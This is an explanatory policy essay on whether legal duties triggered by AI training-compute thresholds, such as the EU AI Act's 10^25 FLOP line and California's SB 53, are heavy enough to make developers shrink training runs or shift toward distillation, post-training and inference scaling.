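# Are the duties triggered by AI compute thresholds heavy enough to change research direction?

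## Compute thresholds and the kinds of duty they trigger

A compute threshold is an amount of training computation, set in law, above which an AI model's developer has extra duties. The developer may have to notify an authority about the model, publish documents about it, test it for dangers or protect it against theft. The European Union has applied such thresholds since August 2025, and several American legal instruments contain one.

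Policy researchers disagree about whether these duties change how developers build AI. Some hold that a threshold only selects models for a closer look, and that the burden is too small to affect how anyone trains them. Others expect developers to train smaller models and gain capability in other ways. Much of the disagreement is about how heavy the duties are, which varies widely between laws.

### Counting operations

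Training an AI model means running large amounts of data through it and adjusting its parameters, the numbers (often billions) that make up the model. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations this takes. It is usually measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations, each of which is one addition or multiplication of decimal numbers. FLOP per second is a different unit that measures a chip's speed.

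The formula in the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) multiplies the number of chips by the running time, the peak speed of each chip and the share of that peak which the chips reach in practice. Take 10,000 Nvidia H100s, each with a peak of 989 trillion FLOP per second, and assume (as the Commission does in its worked examples) that they average half of it. Run them for 2 million seconds, a little over 23 days:

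10,000 × 2,000,000 s × 989 × 10^12 FLOP/s × 0.5 ≈ 10^25 FLOP

10^26 FLOP is ten times 10^25, so it would keep the same chips busy for about 230 days. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) estimates the chip rental at roughly $7 million for 10^25 and $70 million for 10^26. It assumes $1.80 an hour for an H100, which it calls rather optimistic, and leaves out staff and all the experiments before the final run. At that price the 10^25 run described above would cost about $10 million. The paper's estimate is lower, presumably because it assumes busier chips.

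### Why lawmakers count compute

Lawmakers could have based the thresholds on other measures, such as a model's score on a test of hacking skill or its number of users. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which California's governor requested, compares such measures partly by when a developer first learns the figure. Developers know training compute first, because they estimate it for their budgets before training starts. Test results are available only once the model exists, and user numbers only after release. A law can hardly require a developer to take care over training data if the developer learns only after release that the law covers its model.

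Compute is also easy to calculate, and Heim and Koessler point out that a cloud company could check the figure without seeing the model. But compute is a crude measure of risk. More compute tends to lower a model's prediction error, lower error tends to bring more capability, and more capability tends to bring more risk, though each of these relationships is loose. Many defenders of thresholds therefore want them only as an initial filter.

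In the EU, a provider (the AI Act's word for a developer that puts a model on the market) should estimate its total training compute before starting pre-training, the main run on a very large body of data. If the estimate passes 10^25 FLOP, the provider must notify the Commission within two weeks. The notice gives the estimate to two significant digits and explains the method. A provider whose estimate falls short has to keep tracking the total and notify the Commission if it later passes the threshold.

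The same timing makes avoidance possible, because a developer that can tell from its budget whether a training run will cross the threshold can still change the plan. Under a threshold based on user numbers, the training run is over before anyone knows whether the law applies.

### The main lines

| Training compute | Instrument | What a developer owes above the line | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^23 FLOP | EU AI Act, as the Commission interprets it | Technical documentation, a copyright policy, a public summary of training content | Applies since August 2025 |
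| 10^25 FLOP | EU AI Act, Article 51 | All of the above, plus notification, evaluations, risk mitigation, incident reports and cybersecurity | Applies since August 2025 |
| 10^26 FLOP | US Executive Order 14110 | Reports to the federal government | Issued October 2023, since rescinded |
| 10^26 FLOP | California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act | Published safety information, incident reports | California since January 2026, New York from January 2027 |

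The EU amended its AI Act in July 2026, postponing many rules for "high-risk" uses of AI but keeping the original dates for the duties on general-purpose models, according to *EU Digital Omnibus On AI Enters Into Force* on the legal site Mondaq.

The thresholds are less firm than they appear in the table. The Commission treats a model trained with more than 10^23 FLOP as general-purpose if it can generate language, or images or video from text. A model that can only transcribe speech does not qualify, even if its developer used 10^24 FLOP to train it. Under *Article 51* of the Act, a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is presumed to have "high impact capabilities" and therefore to carry systemic risk. The provider may try to rebut that presumption, but the duties apply while the Commission considers the argument. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as carrying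 systemic risk, and it can change the threshold.

Whether a model crosses a threshold depends partly on which compute is counted. In the EU, a provider checking whether its model reaches 10^25 should as a rule include all compute that contributed to the model's capabilities. That covers fine-tuning after the main run and generating private synthetic data (training data that a model produces). If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten, the compute for all 100 counts. Safety evaluations and failed experiments don't count. Heim and Koessler would count only pre-training, partly because fine-tuning usually took about 1% as much compute when they wrote. Developers have since begun using much more compute for reinforcement learning, so the 1% figure is a poor estimate today.

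The position of the thresholds relative to the best models has also changed. In July 2024, Heim and Koessler knew of perhaps a handful of models above 10^25 and none officially above 10^26. David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, now puts leading models at roughly 10^27, a hundred times the EU's threshold, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026). Sacks was arguing against a proposed American threshold at 10^25 and has a reason to stress the gap. If he's right, the companies deciding whether to cross 10^25 are no longer the largest laboratories.

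### A ladder of duties

The lightest duty a threshold can trigger is notification. The developer has to estimate the model's compute, tell an authority that the model exists or is in development, and answer the authority's questions. It can still train exactly the model it had planned.

Public disclosure is a heavier duty because competitors, journalists and opposing lawyers can also read what the developer discloses. The EU's public summary of training content is one example. A developer can't avoid this duty by cutting a run's compute from just above 10^25 to just below it, because it applies to general-purpose models, which start at around 10^23.

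Substantive duties require a developer to do something to the model or the firm, such as evaluating the model, reducing the risks it finds, securing the model's parameters or submitting to an audit. These duties need specialist staff and can delay a release if testing has to finish first. Incident reporting is closer in burden to these duties than to notification, because a firm must monitor its model to have anything to report.

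The heaviest duty is premarket approval, under which a developer may not release a model until an authority consents. Medicines are regulated this way, but none of the instruments in the table requires it. The EU comes nearest, because since 2 August 2026 the Commission can evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). But a developer there may still release a model without asking, and the Commission has to act to stop it. Under premarket approval, the developer would have to wait for consent and would earn nothing from the model in the meantime.

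"Notification-level" therefore accurately describes only the first rung, and one threshold often triggers several rungs at once. A provider that passes 10^25 in the EU must give the two-week notice and meet all the substantive duties. A draft federal bill that the AI company Anthropic has shared with members of Congress also combines testing, published safety plans, incident reports and regular review by outside evaluators, according to the law firm Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). Under the bill, the government could block a model only by persuading a federal judge that the model posed a near-term risk of catastrophic harm. The bill therefore covers the lower three rungs but does not require approval.

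Executive Order 14110 is harder to classify. On paper, it called for companies to report training runs, how they protected the model's parameters, and the results of red-teaming, which means deliberate attempts to make a model do harm. Heim and Koessler note that the order didn't compel any company to run those tests, but they think it pushed companies to do so because a company with nothing to report would look irresponsible. Elsewhere in the same paper, they list red-teaming as something the order required, which shows how easy it is to confuse a duty to report tests with a duty to run them. An estimate of the cost of "reporting" may or may not include the work being reported, and the two figures could be far apart.

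### Two costs and three decisions

A developer that exceeds a threshold takes on staff time, evaluations, delay, disclosure and legal exposure. A developer that stays below it accepts a weaker model, extra engineering to make up for the lost compute, and some remaining legal risk, because the Commission can still designate the model. A developer that weighs only these two sets of burdens will stay below the threshold when the second is smaller.

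Nearly all of the burden of crossing a threshold arrives at once, since Article 51 puts a model at 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP in the same class as one at 10^27. The compute a developer must give up to stay under the threshold grows with the size of the model it had planned. A developer that had planned 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP gives up a sixth of its compute to get back to the 10^25 threshold, while one that had planned 10^27 gives up 99%. So a threshold mostly puts pressure on developers whose next model would land close to it anyway.

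Two details in the Commission's guidelines slightly weaken the incentive to stay under the threshold. Providers may develop some risk measures once and apply them to all their models, so a second model above the threshold takes less work than the first. The Commission also accepts compute estimates that are off by up to 30%, so a developer who wants to be sure of finishing under 10^25 would have to plan for no more than about 7.7 × 10^24, which means giving up more compute to avoid the duties.

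A duty could affect whether a developer builds a model at all, how large it makes the training run, and which methods it uses. Only a smaller run or a different method counts as a change of research direction, because these alter what the company's researchers work on. A company that cancels a project because of a threshold has changed its business plan but not how it builds AI. The same is true of a company that keeps a finished model out of Europe, where the duties apply to models on the EU market wherever the provider is based.

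In practice, the size of a training run and the method tend to change together, because a developer that shrinks its run will look for other ways to gain capability. Developers usually consider three techniques.

Distillation means training a smaller model on the outputs of a larger one, so that the small model gains much of the large one's skill with a fraction of the compute. Under the EU's counting rules, the small model's total includes the compute used to generate any training data that isn't publicly accessible, but not the compute that trained the large model.

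Post-training is all the training that follows the main run. It includes fine-tuning on selected examples and reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training reinforces the attempts that score well. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that improvements made after the main run can be equivalent to using 5 to 20 times more training compute.

Inference scaling means using more computation when a model is run, for instance by generating many answers and choosing among them, or by letting the model reason longer before it replies. It can improve performance without adding to training compute. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, compared the EU, US and UK threshold regimes and found that none attaches a duty to inference compute.

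## The view that thresholds only select models for scrutiny

A compute threshold gives a developer reason to turn to distillation, post-training or inference scaling only if crossing it has consequences the developer wants to avoid. On one view those consequences are minor, because a threshold only selects models for closer scrutiny. Heim and Koessler (2024) defend this account of thresholds in detail. But they write about how governments should use thresholds, and inferring from their argument that thresholds don't affect research direction requires premises they don't supply.

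### Why a crude measure calls for light duties

Heim and Koessler think lawmakers have to settle five questions together: which risks to counter, which models could pose them, what measurable feature those models share, at what value of that feature the risk begins, and what to require above it. They choose training compute as the feature. Some of its merits help regulators, such as being cheap to calculate and known before training starts. Others concern how a developer would respond to a threshold.

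Compute is linked to capability, since prediction error falls in a regular pattern, known as the scaling law, as compute grows. Compute also tracks spending, so a threshold at the right level covers firms that can afford to comply and spares startups and universities. This protection weakens over time because the compute a dollar buys on machine-learning chips has been doubling about every 2.1 years.

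The main advantage of a compute threshold here is that it is hard to circumvent. A developer that uses less compute with the same model architecture and training algorithm gets a less capable model. A test score is easier to manipulate, since a developer could train a model to do badly on one benchmark without removing the skill the benchmark was meant to detect.

Heim and Koessler argue that a regulator loses little when a developer cuts its compute, because the resulting model is weaker and so probably less dangerous. They do not predict that developers won't cut. A smaller training run may be harmless to the regulator, but it is the effect in dispute when we ask whether thresholds change research. They also count better algorithms, which reach the same capability with less compute, as natural progress and not as circumvention. But a firm might move staff onto efficiency research to stay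 below 10^25 FLOP. The threshold would then have changed the firm's research, even though its algorithms would look like anyone else's progress.

Heim and Koessler base their main recommendation on compute's great weakness, which is that it is a poor proxy for risk. They argue that the more crudely a measure tracks risk, the lighter and more provisional the duties attached to it should be. A compute threshold should therefore serve as an initial filter that brings a model to the attention of the regulator and the developer's own safety staff. Mitigation measures, such as restricting who can use the model, should depend on tests of whether the model has reached a capability threshold, a level of dangerous skill that calls for specific safeguards, and not on compute alone.

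They point out that other regulators already work this way. The US Environmental Protection Agency carries out a full ecological risk assessment only if a contaminant exceeds a set concentration. The EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms with at least 45 million monthly EU users to assess the systemic risks they create. These comparisons show that a simple number can usefully start an inquiry, but they are less helpful for judging whether developers would avoid a threshold. Contamination is already in the ground when the agency measures it, and few platforms would turn users away to escape a risk assessment, whereas an AI developer chooses its training compute in advance.

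### What happens to a model above the line

Heim and Koessler give thresholds two main functions. The first is to help regulators anticipate developments, through notices that a large model is being built and reports of serious incidents. The second is to make companies devote enough resources to understanding their own models, through evaluations and risk assessments. Neither function requires a developer to change the model it builds.

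Proponents of this view also accept a few precautions that apply before anyone knows whether a model is dangerous, most clearly security. If thieves copy a model's parameters during training, it is too late to protect the model once tests show it is dangerous. A developer should therefore protect a large training run from the start, and should be free to relax the protection if tests later show that the model poses little risk. Proponents would let compute alone trigger stricter measures only where the threshold is so high that it affects just a handful of wealthy companies.

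Existing laws mostly met this standard in 2024. Heim and Koessler approved of Executive Order 14110 because it concentrated on reporting. They thought the EU AI Act's notification and incident reporting requirements gave regulators visibility, and that its evaluations provided the closer scrutiny that should follow. The Act's duties to reduce systemic risks and ensure cybersecurity fitted less well, since both apply as soon as a model is classified as having systemic risk.

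They answered that the codes of practice, which spell out how a provider can comply, should vary the required safeguards with evaluation results. They also relied on the provider's right to argue that its model carries no systemic risk despite its compute. The code for general-purpose models did not yet exist when they wrote, so on this point they were recommending an interpretation of the Act more than describing how it worked.

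### Two stages, and what would replace them

California's governor, Gavin Newsom, criticized compute thresholds when he vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. The bill would have put safety duties on developers of models that used more than 10^26 operations and over $100 million of compute. Newsom questioned whether a law should cover models based on their cost and computation instead of their actual risks.

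*Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, which the AI policy publication Transformer ran the following month, answered him with a two-stage scheme. First, developers test every model above a compute threshold for dangerous capabilities, such as helping an amateur build a biological weapon. The government then restricts a model only if the tests give it reason to.

Transformer suggested a moving threshold, set at first above the compute used for OpenAI's GPT-4 and below what people then expected GPT-5 to use. Leading models tend to arrive in waves of similar capability, so regulators can learn something about every model at that level by testing one wave. If the tests found nothing dangerous, the government would raise the threshold and wait for the next wave. The duties would always fall on the few companies training the largest models and would never reach smaller firms.

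Transformer also argued that the critics' own proposal would burden startups more than a threshold does. A law based directly on what models can do would require testing all of them. Developers would run thousands of expensive evaluations on models that nobody expects to be dangerous, and many startups could not afford theirs. Other possible triggers, such as the number of users or the money spent on a model, track its performance less well than compute does.

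Matteo Pistillo and Suzanne Van Arsdale of the Institute for Law & AI, with Heim and other co-authors, reach a similar judgement in *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* (2025). They write that in-depth testing is slow and expensive, can hold back small organisations and academics, and leaves developers unsure whether a law covers them until they have paid to train the model.

This argument is a good reply to critics who want capability tests to decide which models the law covers. But other critics want governments to impose no duties on training and to regulate AI where people use it, such as in hiring or medicine, which would cost a startup nothing at the training stage. The argument also includes no measurement of either scheme's burden, and a filter can be far less burdensome than testing every model while still placing heavy duties on developers above the threshold.

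The claim that testing would ruin startups also creates a problem for the wider view. If evaluations are that expensive, they are expensive enough to worry a mid-sized firm whose next model would land just over the threshold. Transformer avoids this problem by letting the threshold rise faster than such firms can grow, but a fixed threshold doesn't protect them in that way.

### The 2025 versions

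Later proponents of this view still treat thresholds as filters but trust them somewhat less. Pistillo and colleagues describe a threshold as "a filter and a trigger for further scrutiny", and want every law that contains one to include a way of updating it. By their count, more than 200 models had passed 10^23 FLOP, up from two in 2017. Heim and Koessler knew of a handful above 10^25, so a threshold at that level filters out most of these models.

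Pistillo and colleagues are more cautious about circumvention than Heim was a year earlier. They still think a threshold is hard to escape, but they make that claim specifically about developers of the most advanced models. They say companies might find creative ways of counting their compute. They also cite other researchers' warning that a developer could train several models below the threshold and combine their outputs. Data centres could also move to countries with looser rules.

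Their most important concession is that a developer could get an equally capable system with less training compute by using more compute to run the model. They expect the running costs to deter many companies from doing this at scale, though it could be profitable for a specialised product or for customers willing to spend more. They also leave open whether post-training and inference should have their own compute thresholds, whereas Heim and Koessler had recommended counting only pre-training. The 2025 article doesn't withdraw the idea of a filter, but it weakens the claim that a developer must give up capability to stay below a threshold.

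The Frontier Model Forum, a trade body founded by several of the biggest AI companies, is even less enthusiastic about compute thresholds. It advises on the safety frameworks in which firms commit to certain precautions. In its brief *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), it describes compute thresholds as "at best" an initial filter. It cites Heim and Koessler for this, but they had called thresholds the best tool currently available for that job.

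The Frontier Model Forum argues that better algorithms have made it possible to build risky systems with less compute than people had assumed. A compute threshold can miss small models with harmful skills and overload evaluators with large models whose skills are all harmless. Most company frameworks therefore rely on capability thresholds. The Forum's members have an interest in rules that leave the judgement of risk to their own tests, but Heim and Koessler also acknowledge both kinds of error.

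### From a filter to an unchanged research plan

None of these writers sets out to prove that thresholds leave research alone. Their material supports an argument for it that runs as follows:

1. Crossing a threshold brings examination of the model, and no ban on training or releasing it.
2. Examination costs little beside the training run.
3. A model trained with less compute is less capable.
4. The capability that a developer would lose by staying below the threshold is worth more to it than the examination costs.

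It follows that avoidance doesn't pay, and the developer trains the model it had planned.

Heim and Koessler present the premise that thresholds only select models for scrutiny mainly as a recommendation to lawmakers. They also state that less compute means less capability if the architecture and algorithm stay the same. They add that post-training is unlikely to let a model skip several generations of compute growth, and that some post-training techniques work better on larger models. A developer that stays below the threshold and invests in post-training would improve its model, but a rival that crosses the threshold could use the same techniques and keep its lead. The concession about inference is a reason to hold the premise about compute and capability less firmly than they did in 2024.

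They don't say that examining a model is cheap compared with training it. The closest they come is to say that firms able to pay for large training runs are also better able to carry regulatory burdens. But firms that can afford those burdens may still care what they cost, and elsewhere they say that thorough capability evaluations take significant effort.

Large developers' existing practices support this premise better. Companies already produce much of the information that a disclosure law would require, as Bommasani and colleagues point out, so passing it on costs considerably less than producing it would. Capability thresholds are common in company frameworks, which suggests that companies also already do much of the testing a law would require. A firm that already tests its models for dangerous skills would only have to make up the difference between its own standard and the law's,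 while a firm without a safety team would have to start from nothing.

Whether examination is cheap relative to a training run also depends on the size of the run. If an examination cost $1 million, a figure chosen only for illustration, it would add about 1.4% to the $70 million that Heim and Koessler estimate for renting the chips for a 10^26 FLOP run, and 14% to the $7 million for a 10^25 FLOP run. If compute keeps getting cheaper at the pace they cite, a 10^25 FLOP run would cost about $1.75 million roughly four years later, and the same examination would add 57%. The premise that examination is cheap therefore weakens each year if the threshold stays fixed while chips improve.

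Nobody defends the premise about value. It is plausible for a company whose plans lie far above the threshold. But a developer just over the threshold can avoid the examination by giving up perhaps a tenth of its compute, so it should compare the burden of the examination with the value of that last tenth rather than the value of the whole training run.

### When the filter leads to something heavy

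The weakest part of this view is its assumption that selected models are only examined. The word "filter" describes how a law selects models but not what it then requires of their developers, and the burden is light only if those requirements are.

Several proposals that Pistillo and colleagues collect would use a compute threshold to trigger much more than scrutiny. In 2024, a group of four US senators led by Mitt Romney proposed a framework in which a developer above a threshold would have to give notice of its plans, evaluate its model and obtain a licence before deploying it. A model bill from the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, would have required a permit before training or deployment for the models it ranked as most concerning, which it defined by compute. The researchers Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil suggested a moratorium on models above 10^24 FLOP. These thresholds select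 models just as the EU's does, but a developer facing a licence requirement or a moratorium would have a strong reason to train something smaller or work on a different kind of system.

Heim and Koessler advise lawmakers not to base costly and final duties on a measure as crude as compute, and most of these schemes conflict with that advice. Unless a legislature has followed it, their defence of thresholds does not support the prediction that developers will carry on as before, so each law has to be checked separately.

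Even the removable precautions are a heavier burden than they seem when a developer is planning a training run. The developer has to secure the run before it starts and pay for evaluations before their results can show that the model is harmless. The EU doesn't suspend a provider's duties while the Commission considers its rebuttal, so a developer that wins the right to relax its precautions has already paid much of the cost of crossing the threshold. A cautious developer would budget for the full cost without counting on later relief.

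Heim and Koessler also advise lawmakers that, other things being equal, stricter duties should go with a higher threshold, so that they reach fewer and richer firms. Together, the EU's and California's laws do the reverse, since the EU's heavier duties start at 10^25 FLOP and California's lighter ones at 10^26. The AI Act defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models, so Heim and Koessler think the Commission would need to update the threshold as those models advance. That would narrow the gap, but the threshold is still 10^25.

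## The view that thresholds steer developers away from large training runs

As chips get cheaper, a threshold fixed at 10^25 FLOP covers smaller firms every year. Critics expect some of those firms to train smaller models, or to seek capability through methods that don't add to the compute count. Their reasons are the fixed cost of complying, the fear of what a notice might lead to, the sudden jump in duties at a single number, and the weakening link between compute and capability. People often treat these as one argument, but they concern different firms and predict different behaviour, so rebutting one doesn't necessarily rebut the others.

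### Fixed costs and mid-sized developers

Much of the compliance work is about the same for a company of any size. Every company has to learn the law, set up a way to count compute, choose tests and write a procedure for incidents. A firm with billions in revenue can hire a team to do this, while a firm of forty people may have to take engineers off model development. Developers of open-weight models also have less income to cover compliance costs, because anyone can download the parameters and other companies can run the models without paying.

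David Sacks raised this objection on 30 November 2026, after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for federal AI legislation. EconoTimes reported that Sacks said a cutoff at 10^25 FLOP could burden smaller firms and independent developers, and that better-funded laboratories would absorb the costs more easily. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) quotes his earlier post on X, from 17 October, about Anthropic's draft bill. In it, Sacks said some of the bill's ideas could be reasonable "if limited to true frontier companies", but he expected it to "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley".

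These remarks are more about competition than research. Sacks's prediction about Silicon Valley assumes that most startups will train models above the threshold and take on the duties, rather than stay below it to avoid them. He objects to where the threshold is set but not to thresholds in general, since he would accept some of the same duties for companies at the frontier.

The fixed-cost argument can support a claim about research only if it also explains how firms would respond. A mid-sized firm that can't afford the duties could shrink its run, build on another company's model, or drop the project. Shrinking makes sense only for a firm whose planned run is just above the threshold. A firm planning to use 5 × 10^25 FLOP would have to give up 80% of its compute, so it would more likely pay for compliance or drop the project. Fixed costs are therefore a better basis for predicting how many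 independent firms will train large models than for predicting how those firms will do their research.

Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* that France and Germany pushed the European Commission to raise its threshold to ease the burden on local companies. Their lobbying shows that they expected the duties to burden local firms, but not that any firm had planned a smaller model because of them.

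Moving the threshold or exempting small firms could address this concern. Yoshua Bengio, a prominent AI scientist who has long warned about the technology's risks, also supported revising the EU figure, so the idea has backers on both sides of the safety debate. When accused of wanting rules that keep out rivals, Anthropic points to the exemptions for smaller developers in bills it has supported, according to Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026). Such exemptions help startups but not firms that have just outgrown them. Neither EconoTimes nor 24/7 Wall St. reports any figure from Sacks for the cost, and without one nobody can tell how many firms are in that position.

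Critics have made the same complaint about a rule that would have required only reports. In 2024 the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security proposed that developers of large "dual-use" models (those with both civilian and security uses) report on their development work, ownership and cybersecurity. The rule would also have covered companies with large computing clusters. Omaar's *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security on Proposed Rule*, written for the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, argued that compute thresholds could burden open-source projects and hinder innovation. This is hard to believe of any project that can pay for a training run of that size if the only burden is the time it takes to write a report, but easier to believe if developers expect the report to lead to something else.

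### What a notice might lead to

Once a developer notifies an authority, officials can ask it further questions. Its answers may reveal trade secrets, lawyers may later use them in court, and legislators may attach heavier duties to the same threshold. On this argument, a low estimate of compliance costs does little to show that thresholds leave research direction unchanged, because developers are reacting to what they think will come next.

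Sacks's worry about approval is the clearest example. In August 2026 he called Amodei's plan for federal oversight a "DMV for AI", after the offices where American drivers wait for their licences. According to Freedom Bunker, he expected models to line up for government tests and had in mind regulators that take years to clear a new aircraft or drug. A month earlier he had used the strong performance of Kimi K3, a Chinese model, to argue that approval rules would give Chinese developers an opening, according to Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* (2026). Both remarks are about premarket approval, so they can't show how a firm would respond to a notification duty, although they do show what an influential critic expects such duties to become.

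Recent events give him some grounds. In mid-October, Anthropic's draft bill still left the decision to block a model to a judge, and it would have overridden some state laws, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. Six weeks later, Amodei called for a government power to temporarily halt a model's development. He also wanted developers to wait 60 to 90 days before using their newest models to train later ones, according to The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’*. That waiting period would directly govern how laboratories build models, which a notification duty does not. These are proposals from one company's chief executive, but Democrats had just won the midterm elections and the prospects for safety legislation had improved.

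There is also evidence that trade secrets matter to developers. Anthropic and OpenAI both promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company with access like an employee's. The blogger thezvi writes in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that they have fallen short, partly to protect their intellectual property. An evaluator with that access learns far more than an official reading a two-page notice, so the example is stronger evidence about audits than about notification. The essay also describes a way for firms to limit disclosure. Anthropic wrote one safety framework to comply with California's SB 53 and kept its own policy alongside it.

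Legal exposure is harder to assess. Amodei wants companies to remain liable for harm caused by a lack of reasonable care even when they have complied with AI legislation. The risk assessments a developer writes under such a law could later help a plaintiff show that it knew about a danger. But this kind of liability applies to models of every size, so a developer can't avoid it by staying under 10^25 FLOP. Records of careful testing might also help in its defence.

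How much a developer fears giving notice depends on how likely it thinks further duties are to follow. If a notice took $50,000 of staff time and had a one in ten chance of leading to duties that cost $20 million (these figures are invented), the expected cost of those duties would be $2 million, forty times the cost of the notice.

That calculation overstates the effect on the next training run, because it includes risks that the developer would face anyway. If Congress passes a stricter law in 2028, the law will apply to models trained in 2028, whether or not their developer sent a notice in 2026. Staying below the threshold today avoids the stricter law only if that law also covers models already released. Fear of stricter rules should therefore matter more for commitments that last for years, such as building a data centre or hiring a team that specialises in very large runs. A developer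 that stays small for this reason is also assuming that legislators won't lower the threshold.

The laboratories with the most valuable secrets and the greatest legal exposure have the most reason to fear the duties, but they train models far above 10^25 FLOP and would find the threshold hardest to avoid. Two of them are asking for more regulation. Sacks calls this regulatory capture, meaning that Anthropic wants rules that its rivals can't afford. Whatever the motive, a company that welcomes heavier duties isn't planning smaller models to escape them.

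Rules do not always get stricter. The federal government rescinded Executive Order 14110, and California adopted a law with lighter duties after Newsom vetoed SB 1047. The European Commission gained the power to fine providers of general-purpose models a year after their duties began, but the AI Act had set that date in advance. A developer that expected every US threshold to attract heavier duties would have been wrong so far.

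If governments began to require approval, much of the fear that thresholds deter large training runs would be justified. Amodei said that Anthropic had delayed the main training run of its next model by at least six weeks to improve its safeguards, and he called this "very substantial" in a race where American laboratories are rarely more than a few months apart. Waiting for government tests could easily take that long.

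### A jump in duties at one number

The fixed-cost argument depends on how rich a firm is, while the argument from the jump in duties at the threshold depends on how close the firm's planned run is to it. A startup planning a run of 5 × 10^25 FLOP may struggle to pay for the duties, but it has little reason to shrink the run because of the jump. A wealthy laboratory planning a small model at 1.05 × 10^25 FLOP can easily pay, but it could avoid the duties by cutting its compute by about 5%.

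Economists call such a sudden jump in liability a notch. Suppose a developer would train a model with T FLOP if there were no law, and crossing a threshold of L FLOP costs it C. If T is above L, the developer should cut the run to L when the profit it loses by doing so is less than C. The lost profit shrinks toward zero as T gets closer to L, while C stays the same, so any burden should lead developers to cut some runs planned just above the threshold.

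The range is wider than one might guess. A developer that sized its run sensibly kept adding compute until another dollar of compute would have earned back only about a dollar. If it removes the last small slice, it loses some revenue but saves almost as much in chip rental. The net loss therefore grows roughly with the square of the cut:

lost profit ≈ ½ × k × (T − L)²

Here k measures how quickly profit falls as the run moves away from its best size. The developer should cut its run whenever T − L is less than √(2C/k), so the range of planned runs that should be cut grows with the square root of the burden. If a crossing cost of $1 million led every developer planning a run of up to 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP to cut it, a crossing cost of $10,000 would still do so for runs of up to 1.05 × 10^25 FLOP.

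The strongest argument that even light duties change behaviour is that a developer can avoid them by trimming a run to below the threshold. This doesn't assume that developers fear the duties or can't afford them. It predicts bunching, an unusual cluster of models just under the threshold. But the predicted change is small, because a laboratory that trims 5% from a run will use the same architecture, data and staff, and work on the same problems.

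The range may contain few developers. If planned runs were spread evenly on a logarithmic scale between 10^24 and 10^27 FLOP, the $1 million burden would affect about one in 17 and the $10,000 burden about one in 140. Real plans won't be so evenly spread, but the affected share should shrink in a similar way as the burden falls.

The square-root result also assumes that the developer has chosen the most profitable size for its training run. A startup that spends all its money on one run would usually have preferred a larger one, so any compute it gives up is worth more to it than the money it saves. A laboratory competing for first place may lose far more than 5% of its customers if its model comes second. Both would be less willing to shrink their runs than the formula suggests.

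The EU's counting rules also discourage developers from stopping just short of the threshold, because most later training of the model counts toward the same total. A developer that finishes its main run at 9.5 × 10^24 FLOP has only 5 × 10^23 left for reinforcement learning and fine-tuning before it reaches the 10^25 threshold. If the model sells well and the developer wants to keep improving it, stopping short may only have postponed the notice.

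Legislators could reduce the jump in duties by requiring notification at one compute level and evaluations at a higher one. The AI Act partly does this, since its documentation duties start lower, but its heavier duties all begin at 10^25. The argument is therefore stronger against the EU's threshold than against one that triggers a single light duty.

### Methods that the count leaves out

Sara Hooker, who headed the AI company Cohere's research lab, set out the scientific case against compute thresholds in a 2024 essay. Cohere's policy primer *The Limits of Thresholds* (2024) is based on that essay. Both dispute the two steps in the reasoning behind thresholds, from compute to capability and from capability to risk.

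Cohere lists ways to make a model more capable without a matching increase in compute. Developers can remove duplicate or poor examples from the training data, fine-tune the model on instructions, distil a stronger model into it, or let it use tools and look things up. Some of the largest gains have come from new architectures such as the transformer, the 2017 design behind today's language models. Cohere also cites research in which more compute made a model worse at particular tasks. It argues that the training data, the safety work and the setting in which people use a model all affect its risk, and that FLOP measure none of them.

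Its most striking evidence is that some small models outperformed much larger ones. Meta's Llama 3, with 8 billion parameters, did better than Falcon, with 180 billion, and Cohere's own Aya 23, also with 8 billion, beat BLOOM, with 176 billion. But these figures count parameters, and training compute also depends on the amount of data, so a small model trained on a lot of text can use as many FLOP as a large one trained on little. The smaller models were also newer. The comparison shows that methods improved quickly, but not how a newer model would compare with one trained by the same methods with ten times the compute. Cohere sells language models and has an interest in where regulators draw the line.

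Cohere warns that developers might game the threshold instead of addressing risks, but only as one item in a list of possible consequences. Meyers, Schnurr and Larouche (2025) argue more fully in *The AI Act and Technological Neutrality* that a law should not prefer one technical design to another without a strong reason, and that the AI Act does so by classifying models by FLOP. They expect compute to become a poor proxy for risk as distillation, fine-tuning and specialised small models improve, and they want the EU's AI Office to reconsider using it. They wrote the paper for the Centre on Regulation in Europe, a think tank, with support or input from members including Amazon and Microsoft.

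If this view is right, a threshold works like a tax on training compute. Developers near it would put fewer resources into pre-training and more into whatever the law doesn't count. Unlike trimming a run to avoid a jump in duties, this would change what researchers work on, and the shift would grow as the alternatives improved. It could affect any developer with good alternatives, including one planning runs well above the threshold.

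The argument depends on what each law leaves out of its compute count, and the EU's broad count leaves out less than the critics suggest. The important gaps are better algorithms, better data, inference and the training of the larger model used for distillation. A developer gains nothing under the EU's rules by moving its budget from pre-training to reinforcement learning, because the EU counts the compute used for both.

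The best reply to this view is that developers already have a stronger reason to use distillation and better algorithms. Distilled models are cheaper to run, and better algorithms save money regardless of the law. If laboratories do more distillation after a threshold takes effect, the threshold may not be the cause. These methods also work alongside large runs more often than they replace them. A distilled model learns from a larger one, so somebody still has to train the large model, and its owner can profit from a family of smaller models derived from it.

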